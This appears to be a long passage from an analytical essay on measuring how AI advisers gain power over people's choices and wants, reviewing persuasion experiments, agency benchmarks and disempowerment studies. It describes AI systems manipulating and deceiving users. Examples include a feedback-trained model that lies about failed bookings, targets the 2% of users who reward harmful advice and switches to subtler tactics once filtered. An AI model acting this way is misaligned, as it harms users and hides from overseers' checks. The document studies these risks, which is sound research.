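This gain is less than 0.1, so the adviser's best policy is never to cultivate reliance. With a sixteenth round, the gain rises to about 0.102, and cultivating reliance becomes worthwhile.

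The adviser's policy changes abruptly at 16 rounds, but the effect on the person is tiny at first. Only the opening message is worth using to cultivate reliance, and it leaves her following advice 1% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an adviser with 30 rounds would open with 12 cultivating messages and raise ε, the share of the time she follows advice, to about 11%. If the relationship never ended and reliance never faded, the adviser would send 64 cultivating messages and raise ε to about 47%, which would cut the value she can guarantee almost in half.

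A developer who measures reliance only once, before release, would miss all of this, because ε starts at 0 and the conversations then change it. Oberman compares two alternatives, neither of which restores what the person has already lost. A fixed cap on ε limits how much of her guarantee she can lose from then on, though the adviser may still gain by cultivating reliance up to the cap. Resetting the relationship every 15 rounds removes that incentive, but it also erases a memory that may be useful to her.

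These results depend on several assumptions:

- The adviser can recommend anything the person could do, including carrying on as before. Without this, greater reliance could sometimes hinder the adviser.
- When she does not follow the advice, she makes no use of it. A driver who is told to turn left, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route has no place in the model.
- A single number describes her reliance, although people may trust an adviser about recipes and not about money.
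- Her skill without the adviser stays the same. If it declined with disuse, she would lose more, and a reset would not restore it.
- The adviser plans optimally for approval, and approval rises with reliance.

The last assumption produces the incentive, but it is open to doubt because some people might resent an adviser they have come to depend on. Oberman chose the numbers to make the mechanism clear rather than estimating them from real users, so the 16-round figure does not indicate how long a conversation with a real chatbot can safely last. Still, the model shows that an AI system with no interest in power could gain influence merely by seeking approval, and that the length of its memory can matter as much as its character.

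Oberman relates his model to the three dimensions of power, identifying the first with ε and the second with the decline in what a person can guarantee. He leaves the third, the shaping of wants, outside the model because the person keeps the values she started with. His treatment of the second dimension also seems incomplete, because the person in the model always knows every action open to her and loses only the ability to carry out her choice reliably. A purchasing officer who has never heard of the local firms doesn't know all the options, and ε doesn't describe that problem.

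Evaluators could estimate ε for a real adviser by asking people what they intend to do, showing them advice chosen at random, and recording how often they switch to it. Repeating the trial with the same people after three months would show whether their reliance had grown. Some people would switch because the advice gave them good reasons, so the estimate would combine compliance with learning, which Oberman's model treats separately.

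### Testing whether assistants leave decisions to people

Testing what assistants say takes fewer resources than following their users for months. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour they consider supportive of human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. The table gives each behaviour, its test, and the average score across models. A score of 100% would mean that the judge found no fault in any reply.

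| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out information the assistant needs | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, above money or another ordinary benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and says they will act on it | 39.2% |
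| Encourage learning | Asks for help in working out an answer without being given it | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each behaviour and rated them. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 clusters by meaning, and used one message from each. o3 then scored the assistants' replies, starting each at ten points and deducting points for every listed fault. For example, a student asks why a statistic falls as she adds variables to her model, and wants to work out the reason herself. A reply loses seven points if it tells her the answer and four if it asks her no guiding questions.

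The test of deferring decisions is the most directly relevant to who decides. A typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%, while OpenAI's ranged from 2% to 49%. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values, with 25.1%. Newer models were not reliably better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, but its Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so the scores are more useful as evidence that these behaviours vary independently than as a guide to current products.

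To check the judge, o3, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others. The judge is therefore closer to the average view than a typical person is, but the low agreement among people suggests that they have no settled view of what supports agency, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an experienced user may want a direct answer based on a sensible guess and find a clarifying question annoying.

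Sturgeon and colleagues describe their benchmark as a diagnostic tool and warn developers against trying to maximise its scores. This caution is justified because the benchmark scores the assistant's replies but not their effect on the user. An assistant that recommends quitting a job fails the test, but if a real user ignores the advice, the assistant's influence by Dahl's measure is 0. Another assistant might pass by handing the decision back to the user, even though it has already settled the matter by describing only two of the user's five options. The tests are also single exchanges, so they can't detect reliance that builds up over a long relationship.

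### Indicators for a whole society

Influence over individual decisions matters more if it spreads to the institutions that people depend on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever sought power. Citizens steer these institutions partly by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century.

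If AI systems did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue and can therefore neglect their citizens. They also expect losses in one area to spread to others. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that profit lobbying against rules that would protect them. The process could be hard to notice, since people might grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrank.

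Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each area:

- For the economy, they suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to labour, the share that AI produces, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make.
- For culture, they suggest the share of widely read or watched material that AI systems create, how many people have close relationships with AI systems and how deep these are, and how well AI systems can persuade people or move them emotionally.
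- For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

Kulveit and colleagues propose these indicators but don't supply measurements or say what values should cause alarm. They also list as an open question how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Some of the indicators could change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, legislation can grow more complex because lobbyists ask for exemptions, and labour's share of income can fall because companies face less competition.

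The share of decisions that AI systems make is weak evidence of who is in control, although it looks like the most direct indicator in the group. Suppose a bank's AI system approves 10,000 card payments in a day while the board makes ten decisions about strategy. The system has made 99.9% of the decisions, but the board may have lost no control, because it set the rules for approving payments and can change them tomorrow. The percentage also depends on what counts as one decision, since a lending policy can be counted as a single decision or as thousands of decisions about loans.

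A low share of decisions made by AI can be just as misleading. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make every decision but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. AI's share would be zero. Similarly, if the bank's board approved whatever its AI system drafted, the board would still be counted as making ten decisions, even though the system might have determined all of them.

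Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems are already centres of power in their own right, alongside people, states and businesses. They point out that such systems make important decisions with little human involvement, but a company or government may still control them. Their description fits best where the institution that nominally runs a system could no longer change the system's rules or manage without it.

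To find out who controls a decision, an investigator should therefore test whether people can change it. She could slip plainly bad recommendations into the board's papers and count how many it rejects. A board that catches 45 out of 50 has more control than one that catches five, even if both normally approve everything. She could also measure how long the bank would take to go back to using human staff.

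The effect of democratic procedures on outcomes is probably the most useful of the proposed indicators for a whole country, and Dahl's formula offers a way to estimate it. Suppose a government adopts 60% of the policies that most voters favour and 25% of those that most voters oppose, a difference of 35 percentage points. If the difference fell to five points as AI systems took over the drafting of policy, voters would seem to have lost influence, regardless of who signed the laws. Dahl's difficulty with the senator applies here too, because voters may favour a policy only after the government has announced it. If the AI systems that drafted policies also persuaded voters to want them, the difference could stay at 35 points or even grow.

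## Measuring changes in what people believe and want

Measures of who gets their way can miss the third dimension of power. To detect it, an investigator has to establish that an AI system changed what people believe or want, and then judge whether the change was an exercise of power against them. Experiments can provide most of the evidence for the change and can inform the judgement about power, but they can't settle that judgement.

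### Detecting a change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence on wants precisely. They add to the Markov decision process a quantity θ (theta), which stands for everything about a person that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI system influences her if θ is likely to develop differently from how it would if the system did nothing:

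P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | the system acts) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | the system does nothing)

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system, so researchers compare groups. In a randomised before-and-after design, they ask everyone the same question twice and randomly decide who talks to the system about the topic in between. Suppose 400 people rate from 0 to 100 how much they want to stand for public office. Half then discuss their careers with an AI adviser, and half discuss gardening with it. If the average falls from 40 to 30 in the career group and from 40 to 38 in the gardening group, the adviser's effect is a fall of eight points. The other two points of the career group's fall would have happened anyway, perhaps because people were tired or had thought about the question for longer.

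An average can hide large changes. If the adviser pushes everyone further in the direction they already leaned, so that half the ratings rise by ten points and half fall by ten, the average effect is zero. The investigator should also report the effect separately for people who started with high and low ratings.

She also has to separate beliefs from wants. A person's rating may fall because they no longer care about public office or because they now think they would lose. One way to tell is to ask how much they would want the office if they were certain to win it. If that answer stays the same, the adviser has probably changed only the person's belief about their chances. Such a change can still be an exercise of power, especially if the new belief is false, but a correction might undo it.

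### How far AI systems can move attitudes

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI models against skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people held almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

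The researchers gave the humans several advantages. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the ten positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect on agreement compared with the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
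|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models therefore moved people's views by about 13 points. No individual online worker, tournament winner or debater had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who opposed the position at first, 48% of those who talked to an AI model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

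The AI models seem to have won mainly by writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

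These three experiments measured people's attitudes to policies, which depend on both their beliefs and their wants. Someone who hears new figures about a policy may come to support it without changing what she cares about. In the fourth experiment, which measured an action, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI model raised the average donation by about 21p, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p. A person may give more because she has learned what her money can do, even if she values children's lives no more than before. Neither the changes in attitudes nor the larger donations show that an AI system changed anyone's lasting values.

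The experiments also don't show how often AI systems try to persuade people, because the researchers told the models to try. They measured the models' ability to persuade under favourable conditions, since the researchers paid participants to sit through the conversation.

### Follow-up and withdrawal

Researchers can test whether a change lasts by asking the same people the same questions later. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 people answered. Among them, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, so it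 deserves a little less weight than the main results.

An effect of 1.9 points is small for one person but remarkable for a single short conversation that took place months earlier. It is weak evidence about the influence of an adviser someone consults every week. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, or people might grow used to the adviser and stop responding, and these experiments did not test which happens.

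An investigator can study a system already in regular use by taking it away from some of its users. She could randomly select half of a group of willing users to go without their AI adviser for three months, and measure what everyone wants before and after, including a comparison group of people who have never used one. If the wants of the people who stopped drift back towards those of the comparison group, the adviser's influence depended on continued contact. If nothing changes, the adviser may still have had an influence, as the experiment with X's feed showed. She should also record which other chatbots people use instead.

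Political scientists have long relied on unplanned withdrawals of power. In 1974, Lukes suggested watching how people behave when the apparatus of power relaxes, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968. The best-known study of this kind is Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1982, first published in 1980), about the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area of central Appalachia. A London company had owned most of the valley's land since the late nineteenth century. The land produced great wealth, but the people who lived on it were poor and, for long periods, hardly protested.

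This silence could mean that the residents accepted their situation or that power was keeping them from objecting. To find out which, Gaventa looked at what happened when the hold of those in power weakened. He reasoned that residents would start to voice grievances at such times if power had been producing the silence, but not if they accepted their situation. In the valley's history, challenges did tend to appear when control loosened or outside support arrived. He inferred that the earlier acquiescence was at least partly due to power, including power over what residents could imagine asking for.

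Protest that begins once people are safe is good evidence of power but weaker evidence that power had shaped what they wanted. They may have had the same grievances all along and kept quiet from fear, as Scott would expect. The timing helps to tell these cases apart. If miners present a full list of demands the day after the company's guards leave, they had probably wanted those things for years. If the demands take shape over months of meetings, the miners are more likely to be forming new wants. But the organisers who ran the meetings may have shaped those wants, so the investigator has to study their influence too.

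She should also check that people really were silent. In a later article, *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (2019), Gaventa argued that commentators on the region's support for Donald Trump were overlooking widespread resistance there, past and present. An outsider who misses small acts of resistance will wrongly conclude that people are content, and will then mistake the next visible protest for a change in what they believe or want.

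### What conversations can reveal

Researchers set up the conversations in experiments, so experiments can't show how often ordinary use of AI carries this kind of risk. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. Values here means lasting principles, not passing preferences.

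One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable Claude model rated the rest from none to severe for each kind of distortion. The table gives the approximate rates, including those from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential distortion | Example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of reality | The assistant confirms a user's unfounded belief that colleagues are spying on him | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
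| Of value judgements | It tells a user that her partner is toxic and that she deserves better | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Of actions | It writes a message to a user's former partner, which he says he will send as it stands | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Users mostly asked for these replies, with questions such as whether they were in the wrong, and seldom objected to them.

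These rates measure potential, not observed changes in people. For example, two users may ask whether to leave their partners and get the same confident verdict. Their conversations would get the same rating even if one user leaves and the other ignores the advice because she decides that a chatbot knows nothing about her marriage. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls much of what a patient knows about his own health but usually does him good.

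They also looked for signs within the same conversation that this potential had been realised. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, such as users sending a message the assistant had written and then saying it did not sound like them. They found no cases of distorted value judgements, the category closest to AI shaping what people want. This is not reassuring, because the method relied mostly on users recognising the change and saying so before the conversation ended, so it would usually miss people whose values had shifted without their noticing.

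The method could also miss gradual influence. It examined each conversation separately, so an adviser that changed someone's ambition over forty unremarkable conversations might be rated "none" every time. The ratings may also be inaccurate. Over 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that called everything mild would also be within one level unless the human had said severe. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise. They have published their instructions to the classifier, so other developers could run the same analysis on their own products.

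The trend data come from more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Among these, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't be the whole explanation. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or stopped reporting simple errors as these became rarer. The data aren't enough to determine which of these explanations is right or to attribute the rise to any particular model.

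Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more approval than average. They gave below-average approval when there were signs that they had acted against their values or made a judgement that was not their own, which is unsurprising because those signs often included regret. But users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs still gave above-average approval. Relying on satisfaction surveys would therefore mean missing the people whose beliefs had changed most thoroughly.

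### Training an AI system on its users' approval

These ratings matter more if developers use them for training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested what could happen. They took small open models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and repeatedly trained them to earn a thumbs up from simulated users in four settings:

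- In conversations like therapy, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In conversations about politics, it learned to agree with users' views, however extreme.

The advice on smoking comes closest to preference shaping, because those users had not yet decided. The researchers admit that this setting was unrealistic, since the simulated users who tried the harmful thing always enjoyed it and then rated the model more highly.

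In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward bad advice. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other users proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between it and the original model.

A persuasion experiment that reported only averages could miss this too. If an adviser moved 2% of its users by 30 points and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.6 points. The estimates of AI's lead over humans in the policy experiments had margins of error of about 1.5 points, so a difference of 0.6 points would be too small to detect. An investigator should therefore recruit extra participants from groups she suspects are vulnerable, such as people who are lonely or in crisis, and report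 their results separately.

Some remedies made the behaviour harder to detect. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings. Instead, it learned to discourage users from travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

No real people took part, so the experiment shows that training can produce such behaviour if users reward it, but not that users do. Claude's users later rated the riskier conversations more favourably than average, which supplies part of the missing evidence. Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer and use to guide an assistant's training. They had it choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. Its choices were neither much more nor much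 less disempowering than answers picked at random. Raw ratings therefore do favour riskier conversations, but at least one developer's preference model neither strongly reproduced that incentive nor corrected for it.

### Why no version of a person is a neutral judge

A user who gives a thumbs up judges the conversation after it has influenced her. Carroll and colleagues show that relying on what she wanted beforehand, which seems fairer, is also a choice with consequences. In their example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the idea at first and scores each showing at −100. Once he has seen the theories, he believes them and scores each further showing at +100. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0 and the system acts on three successive days.

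| Whose preferences count | Showing the theories every day | Doing nothing | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 | Show them |
| Bob's at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | 0 | Show them |

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this "normatively ambiguous", meaning no plan is best by the standards of every person Bob could become. Any rule for picking a plan has to favor one Bob's standards over another's. Averaging the three scores doesn't avoid this, because someone has to decide how much weight each Bob gets.

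Most readers will side with Bob as he was at the start. But if he had already believed the theories when the system arrived, the same rule would require it to keep showing them to him, and to win him back if he began to doubt them. The researchers call this lock-in. Serving a person's first preferences can also make them miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

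The sums are also the same whatever the story is about. If Bob is a boy who hates practising the piano but would come to love it, many people will side with his later self. So we can't tell from the numbers alone whose preferences should count.

Another option is to judge the system's influence by the preferences Bob would have developed without it. This baseline works best for detecting influence, but if it is also the standard for judging influence, help that improves on what would have happened anyway can't count as a benefit. For example, piano lessons could not count as a benefit to a boy who would otherwise never have touched a piano.

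A stricter rule accepts a plan only if every version of the person that the system's actions could produce would like the plan at least as much as the system doing nothing. For example, it would permit reminding a patient to take medicine if no version of the patient would resent the reminder. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found that each either allowed influence that seems wrong or was too cautious to be very useful. They add that people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem, so AI systems might too.

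### Four tests for telling manipulation from learning

No version of the person is neutral, so an investigator needs other evidence about how a change happened. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines rational persuasion as open influence through reasons, evidence and sound argument. Manipulation is covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide, and deception is manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. These definitions suggest some of the tests below. Suppose a pupil called Maya wants to study law, but after a year with an AI tutor she wants to study geology. A comparison with similar pupils suggests that the tutor caused the change.

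**Deception or pressure.** The investigator checks the tutor's factual claims and looks for threats, false deadlines and attempts to make Maya feel guilty. If she finds falsehoods, she can correct them and ask Maya again. If Maya returns to law on learning that the tutor gave her the wrong salaries for lawyers, the false figures had changed her mind. This test is the easiest to apply, and its results are the easiest to defend in public. But a tutor can also mislead Maya with true statements, for example by describing only the dull parts of working in a law firm and the exciting parts of working on a volcano. The test also doesn't settle whether honest mistakes should count as deception. Many definitions of deception require an intention to mislead, and researchers disagree about whether a language model can have one.

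**Bypassing of reasoning.** To test for this, the investigator varies the quality of the tutor's reasons while keeping its tone and message length the same. If weak reasons move pupils as much as strong ones, something other than the reasons is probably changing their minds. In the policy experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

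That does not prove that the AI models bypassed anyone's reasoning. It isn't irrational for a person to give some weight to a plausible statistic she can't check. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include one that matters to the listener. Both are compatible with ordinary reasoning. People may instead take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which looks more like a weakness that an AI system could exploit. Jones and Bergen accept that there may be no sharp line between rational persuasion and manipulation, and give the selective use of facts as an example.

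**Endorsement after full disclosure.** The investigator shows Maya what the developer trained the tutor to do, what the tutor said over the year, and what it left out about law. She then asks Maya whether she still wants to study geology and whether she approves of how she came to want it. A person persuaded by good reasons can usually understand and accept how they were persuaded, while a manipulated person tends to feel tricked. This test gives more weight to Maya's judgement than the others do.

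This test fails when the influence has changed how Maya judges influence. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant meant to help a woman called Alice eat well. Because its training rewards her satisfaction, it calms her worries about her health until she is happy with unhealthy food. Alice now endorses what it did, though she would have been horrified at the start. The investigator can partly allow for this by showing the same record to pupils who share Maya's earlier ambition but never used the tutor. If Maya approves but most of them feel that the tutor tricked her, her approval is weaker evidence. Disclosure can also change Maya's opinion by itself, so a hostile summary of the year might turn her against a good tutor.

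**The person's earlier values.** Before Maya starts, the investigator asks what she cares about and which changes in herself she would welcome or regret. If Maya chose law because she wanted to protect rivers, geology may serve the same value, in which case only her ambition has changed. If she chose it to help people accused of crimes, her values have changed too. This test can detect influence even if Maya now approves of it. But it also counts against some changes for the better. A boy who has learned to despise his neighbours' religion may say beforehand that he would hate to become tolerant of it, so a teacher who persuaded him to be tolerant would fail the test.

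### Whether to measure this at all

A critic could argue that nobody should try to measure this dimension of power. Education, friendship, advertising and love all change what people want, and nobody's wants are free of influence. An analyst who counts every change as power against the person has to condemn every school, but if she counts only the bad changes, she is measuring how far people have moved from what she approves of. This is the same objection Polsby made to real interests, and AI makes it a practical concern. A government with an official measure of manipulation could declare that a chatbot had manipulated its opponents' supporters, and order the developer to correct their views.

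The argument is a weak objection to detecting changes. A randomised experiment can show whether a tutor moved pupils from law towards other subjects, and people who disagree about the value of law can accept the same result. The analyst's values affect which wants she asks about, but a critic can see that choice and ask about others.

Against the judgement of whether a change wronged someone, the critic is right that no measure is free of values. The best reply is to report the results of several tests side by side instead of combining them, so that readers can see where a value judgement comes in. Suppose an investigator compares two tutors and gets these invented results:

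| Finding | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in pupils' wish to study law, compared with a control group | 20 points | 20 points |
| Factual claims that were false | 2% | 2% |
| Fall when the tutor gave only weak reasons | 4 points | 18 points |
| Pupils who endorsed the change after full disclosure | 85% | 80% |
| Pupils who had said beforehand that they would welcome such a change | 40% | 75% |

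A parent who cares most about how pupils reach their decisions will object to Tutor B, since it persuaded them almost as well with weak reasons as with its usual ones. A parent who thinks a tutor should respect what pupils already believed and wanted will object to Tutor A. The two parents can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about which tutor to ban. If the investigator had averaged the results into a single manipulation score, the tutors might have scored the same, and nobody would have seen that the comparison depended on her choice of weights.

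Reporting the result of each test separately also makes abuse harder. An official who wanted to label a change as manipulation would have to say which test it failed, and his opponents could repeat that test. He could still choose tests that suited him or write a slanted disclosure, so an independent body should choose the tests and write the disclosure before anyone sees the results.

Two of the tests rely on views that AI has not influenced, which will not always be available. A child who has talked to an AI companion since she was four has no earlier values to record. If all her classmates have companions too, there will be no uninfluenced children to review her record. Investigators could still check the companion's claims and vary the quality of its reasons, but they could no longer say what the child would otherwise have wanted. Researchers who want that comparison have to collect the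 data while some children are still growing up without AI companions.

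## One case measured in each way

The measures can disagree about the same assistant, which is easiest to see in a case small enough to work out by hand. In this invented example, an official awards a contract each month to one of four suppliers. On her own, she picks A with probability 0.70 and B, C and D with probability 0.10 each. Her town then gives her an AI assistant. In the first version, the assistant recommends B. In the second, it shortens her list of suppliers. In the third, it no longer advises her, but her choices have changed.

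Before the assistant arrives, the official can give the contract to any of the four suppliers. Her empowerment, the most information her choice could carry about who gets the contract, is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Her POWER, the average reward she could secure across many goals, is 4/5, or 0.80, if each supplier's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Her liking for A affects neither figure, although her actual choices carry only about 1.36 bits because she will probably pick A.

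### The assistant recommends B

If the official follows the recommendation half the time and otherwise chooses as before, the probability that she chooses B rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.55. The probability of A falls to 0.35, and the probabilities of C and D fall to 0.05 each. Dahl's measure is how much the advice changes the probability that she chooses B, which is 0.55 − 0.10, or 0.45.

For A, the same formula gives 0.35 − 0.70, or −0.35. Dahl accepted negative values and noted that the measure does not depend on the influencer's intent. The assistant therefore scores 0.45 whether its developer took a bribe from B or the assistant honestly judged B to be the best.

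The measures of ability depend on whether following the advice counts as the official's own choice. If she can ignore it whenever she likes, she can still give the contract to anyone, so her empowerment stays at 2 bits and her POWER at 0.80. But she may be so used to approving recommendations that half the contracts go to B whatever she intends. In that case, B is certain to win if she intends B, but if she intends any other supplier, that supplier and B each have a 50% chance.

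Her empowerment in that case is the most information her intention can carry about the winner. It reaches this maximum when she aims for A, C and D with a probability of 2/7 each, and for B with 1/7. A, C and D then each win 1/7 of the time and B wins 4/7, so the uncertainty about the winner is about 1.66 bits. Knowing her intention leaves 1 bit of uncertainty when she aims for A, C or D and none when she aims for B, an average of 6/7 of a bit. The difference, log₂ 1.75 or about 0.81 bits, is her empowerment. Her POWER is 0.65, because half the time she gets the best of four random rewards, which averages 0.80, and half the time she gets B's, which averages 0.50.

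Oberman's guaranteed value, which is what she can secure whatever the assistant says, is lower still. If she cares only about one supplier getting the contract, the assistant could recommend another, and her supplier would get it only half the time. This holds even if she wants B, since the assistant might recommend C next month. Averaged over the same random rewards, the worst possible advice would leave her with 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50, because the worst of four random rewards averages 0.20. An official with only one supplier to choose from would also score 0.50.

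An evaluator can find out which set of figures applies by asking the official to choose A every month for a year while the assistant keeps recommending B. If A gets all twelve contracts, the official had kept her ability and was choosing to defer. If B still gets about six, she had lost some of that ability.

### The assistant shortens the list

In the second version, the assistant gives no advice, but the form it prepares offers only B and D. The official can now bring about two outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, and her POWER is 2/3, or 0.67. She can no longer choose A, which she used to choose 70% of the time. A test that compares her choices with and without a recommendation does not detect this loss of options, because the assistant makes no recommendation.

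Dahl's formula still works if the evaluator treats the omission as the assistant's action. The omission lowers the probability of A by 0.70. If the official likes B and D equally, as her earlier choices suggest, each now has a probability of 0.50, which is an increase of 0.40 for B.

Empowerment and POWER would be the same for any two suppliers. A list of A and B would score 1 bit and 0.67, just as the list of B and D does, even though the official used to choose A or B 80% of the time and B or D only 20% of the time. To learn how much the list matters to her, an evaluator has to look at which suppliers it leaves out.

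A short list can also help someone who makes mistakes. Suppose the official finds the files confusing, and picks the supplier she wants only half the time from a list of four but three-quarters of the time from a list of two. Heitzig and Potham's measure takes her chance of getting each supplier if she wanted it, squares each chance, adds up the squares, and takes the logarithm of the sum. With four suppliers, the sum is 4 × 0.5², or 1, which gives 0 bits. With two, it is 2 × 0.75², or 1.125, which gives about 0.17 bits. By this measure, the short list makes her slightly more powerful, even though she can't have A.

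Irrelevant choices can hide the loss altogether. If the assistant lists only B and D but lets her print the order in any of eight colours, she can bring about 16 outcomes, so her empowerment is 4 bits, twice what it was when she could choose any supplier. Her POWER is 16/17, or 0.94, if each combination of supplier and colour has its own random reward. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this problem has no upper limit. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot gives her 9 bits of empowerment if it lets her flip seven useless switches but blocks all four goals, and about 3.7 bits if it freezes the switches and lets her attain any of the goals.

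The form could also offer all four names but send every order to the wrong firm, so that choosing A always hires B, for example. Her empowerment would still be 2 bits, because her choice would still determine who got the contract. POWER would stay at 0.80, because it is calculated as if she had worked out the swap and ordered accordingly. To detect the fault, an evaluator has to measure how often she gets the supplier she wants when she acts as she normally would. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that this figure can fall to zero without reducing how much an observer could learn about her goal from what happens.

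The measures also disagree in less extreme cases than these. In 1,000 randomly generated environments without useless switches or swapped orders, ranking situations by empowerment and ranking them by how well a person could attain her goals had an average rank correlation of 0.58, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly four in five pairs of situations.

### After six months

In the third version, the assistant recommended B for six months and then stopped. The official has the full list and gets no advice, but she still chooses as she did when the assistant was advising her. She picks A with probability 0.35, B with probability 0.55, and C and D with probability 0.05 each.

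Every measure of her ability has returned to its original value. She could give the contract to any supplier, so her empowerment is 2 bits, her POWER is 0.80, and she can guarantee whichever supplier she wants. Her actual choices are slightly harder to guess, so the information they carry has risen from 1.36 to 1.44 bits. An evaluator who used that figure would report a small gain in her influence.

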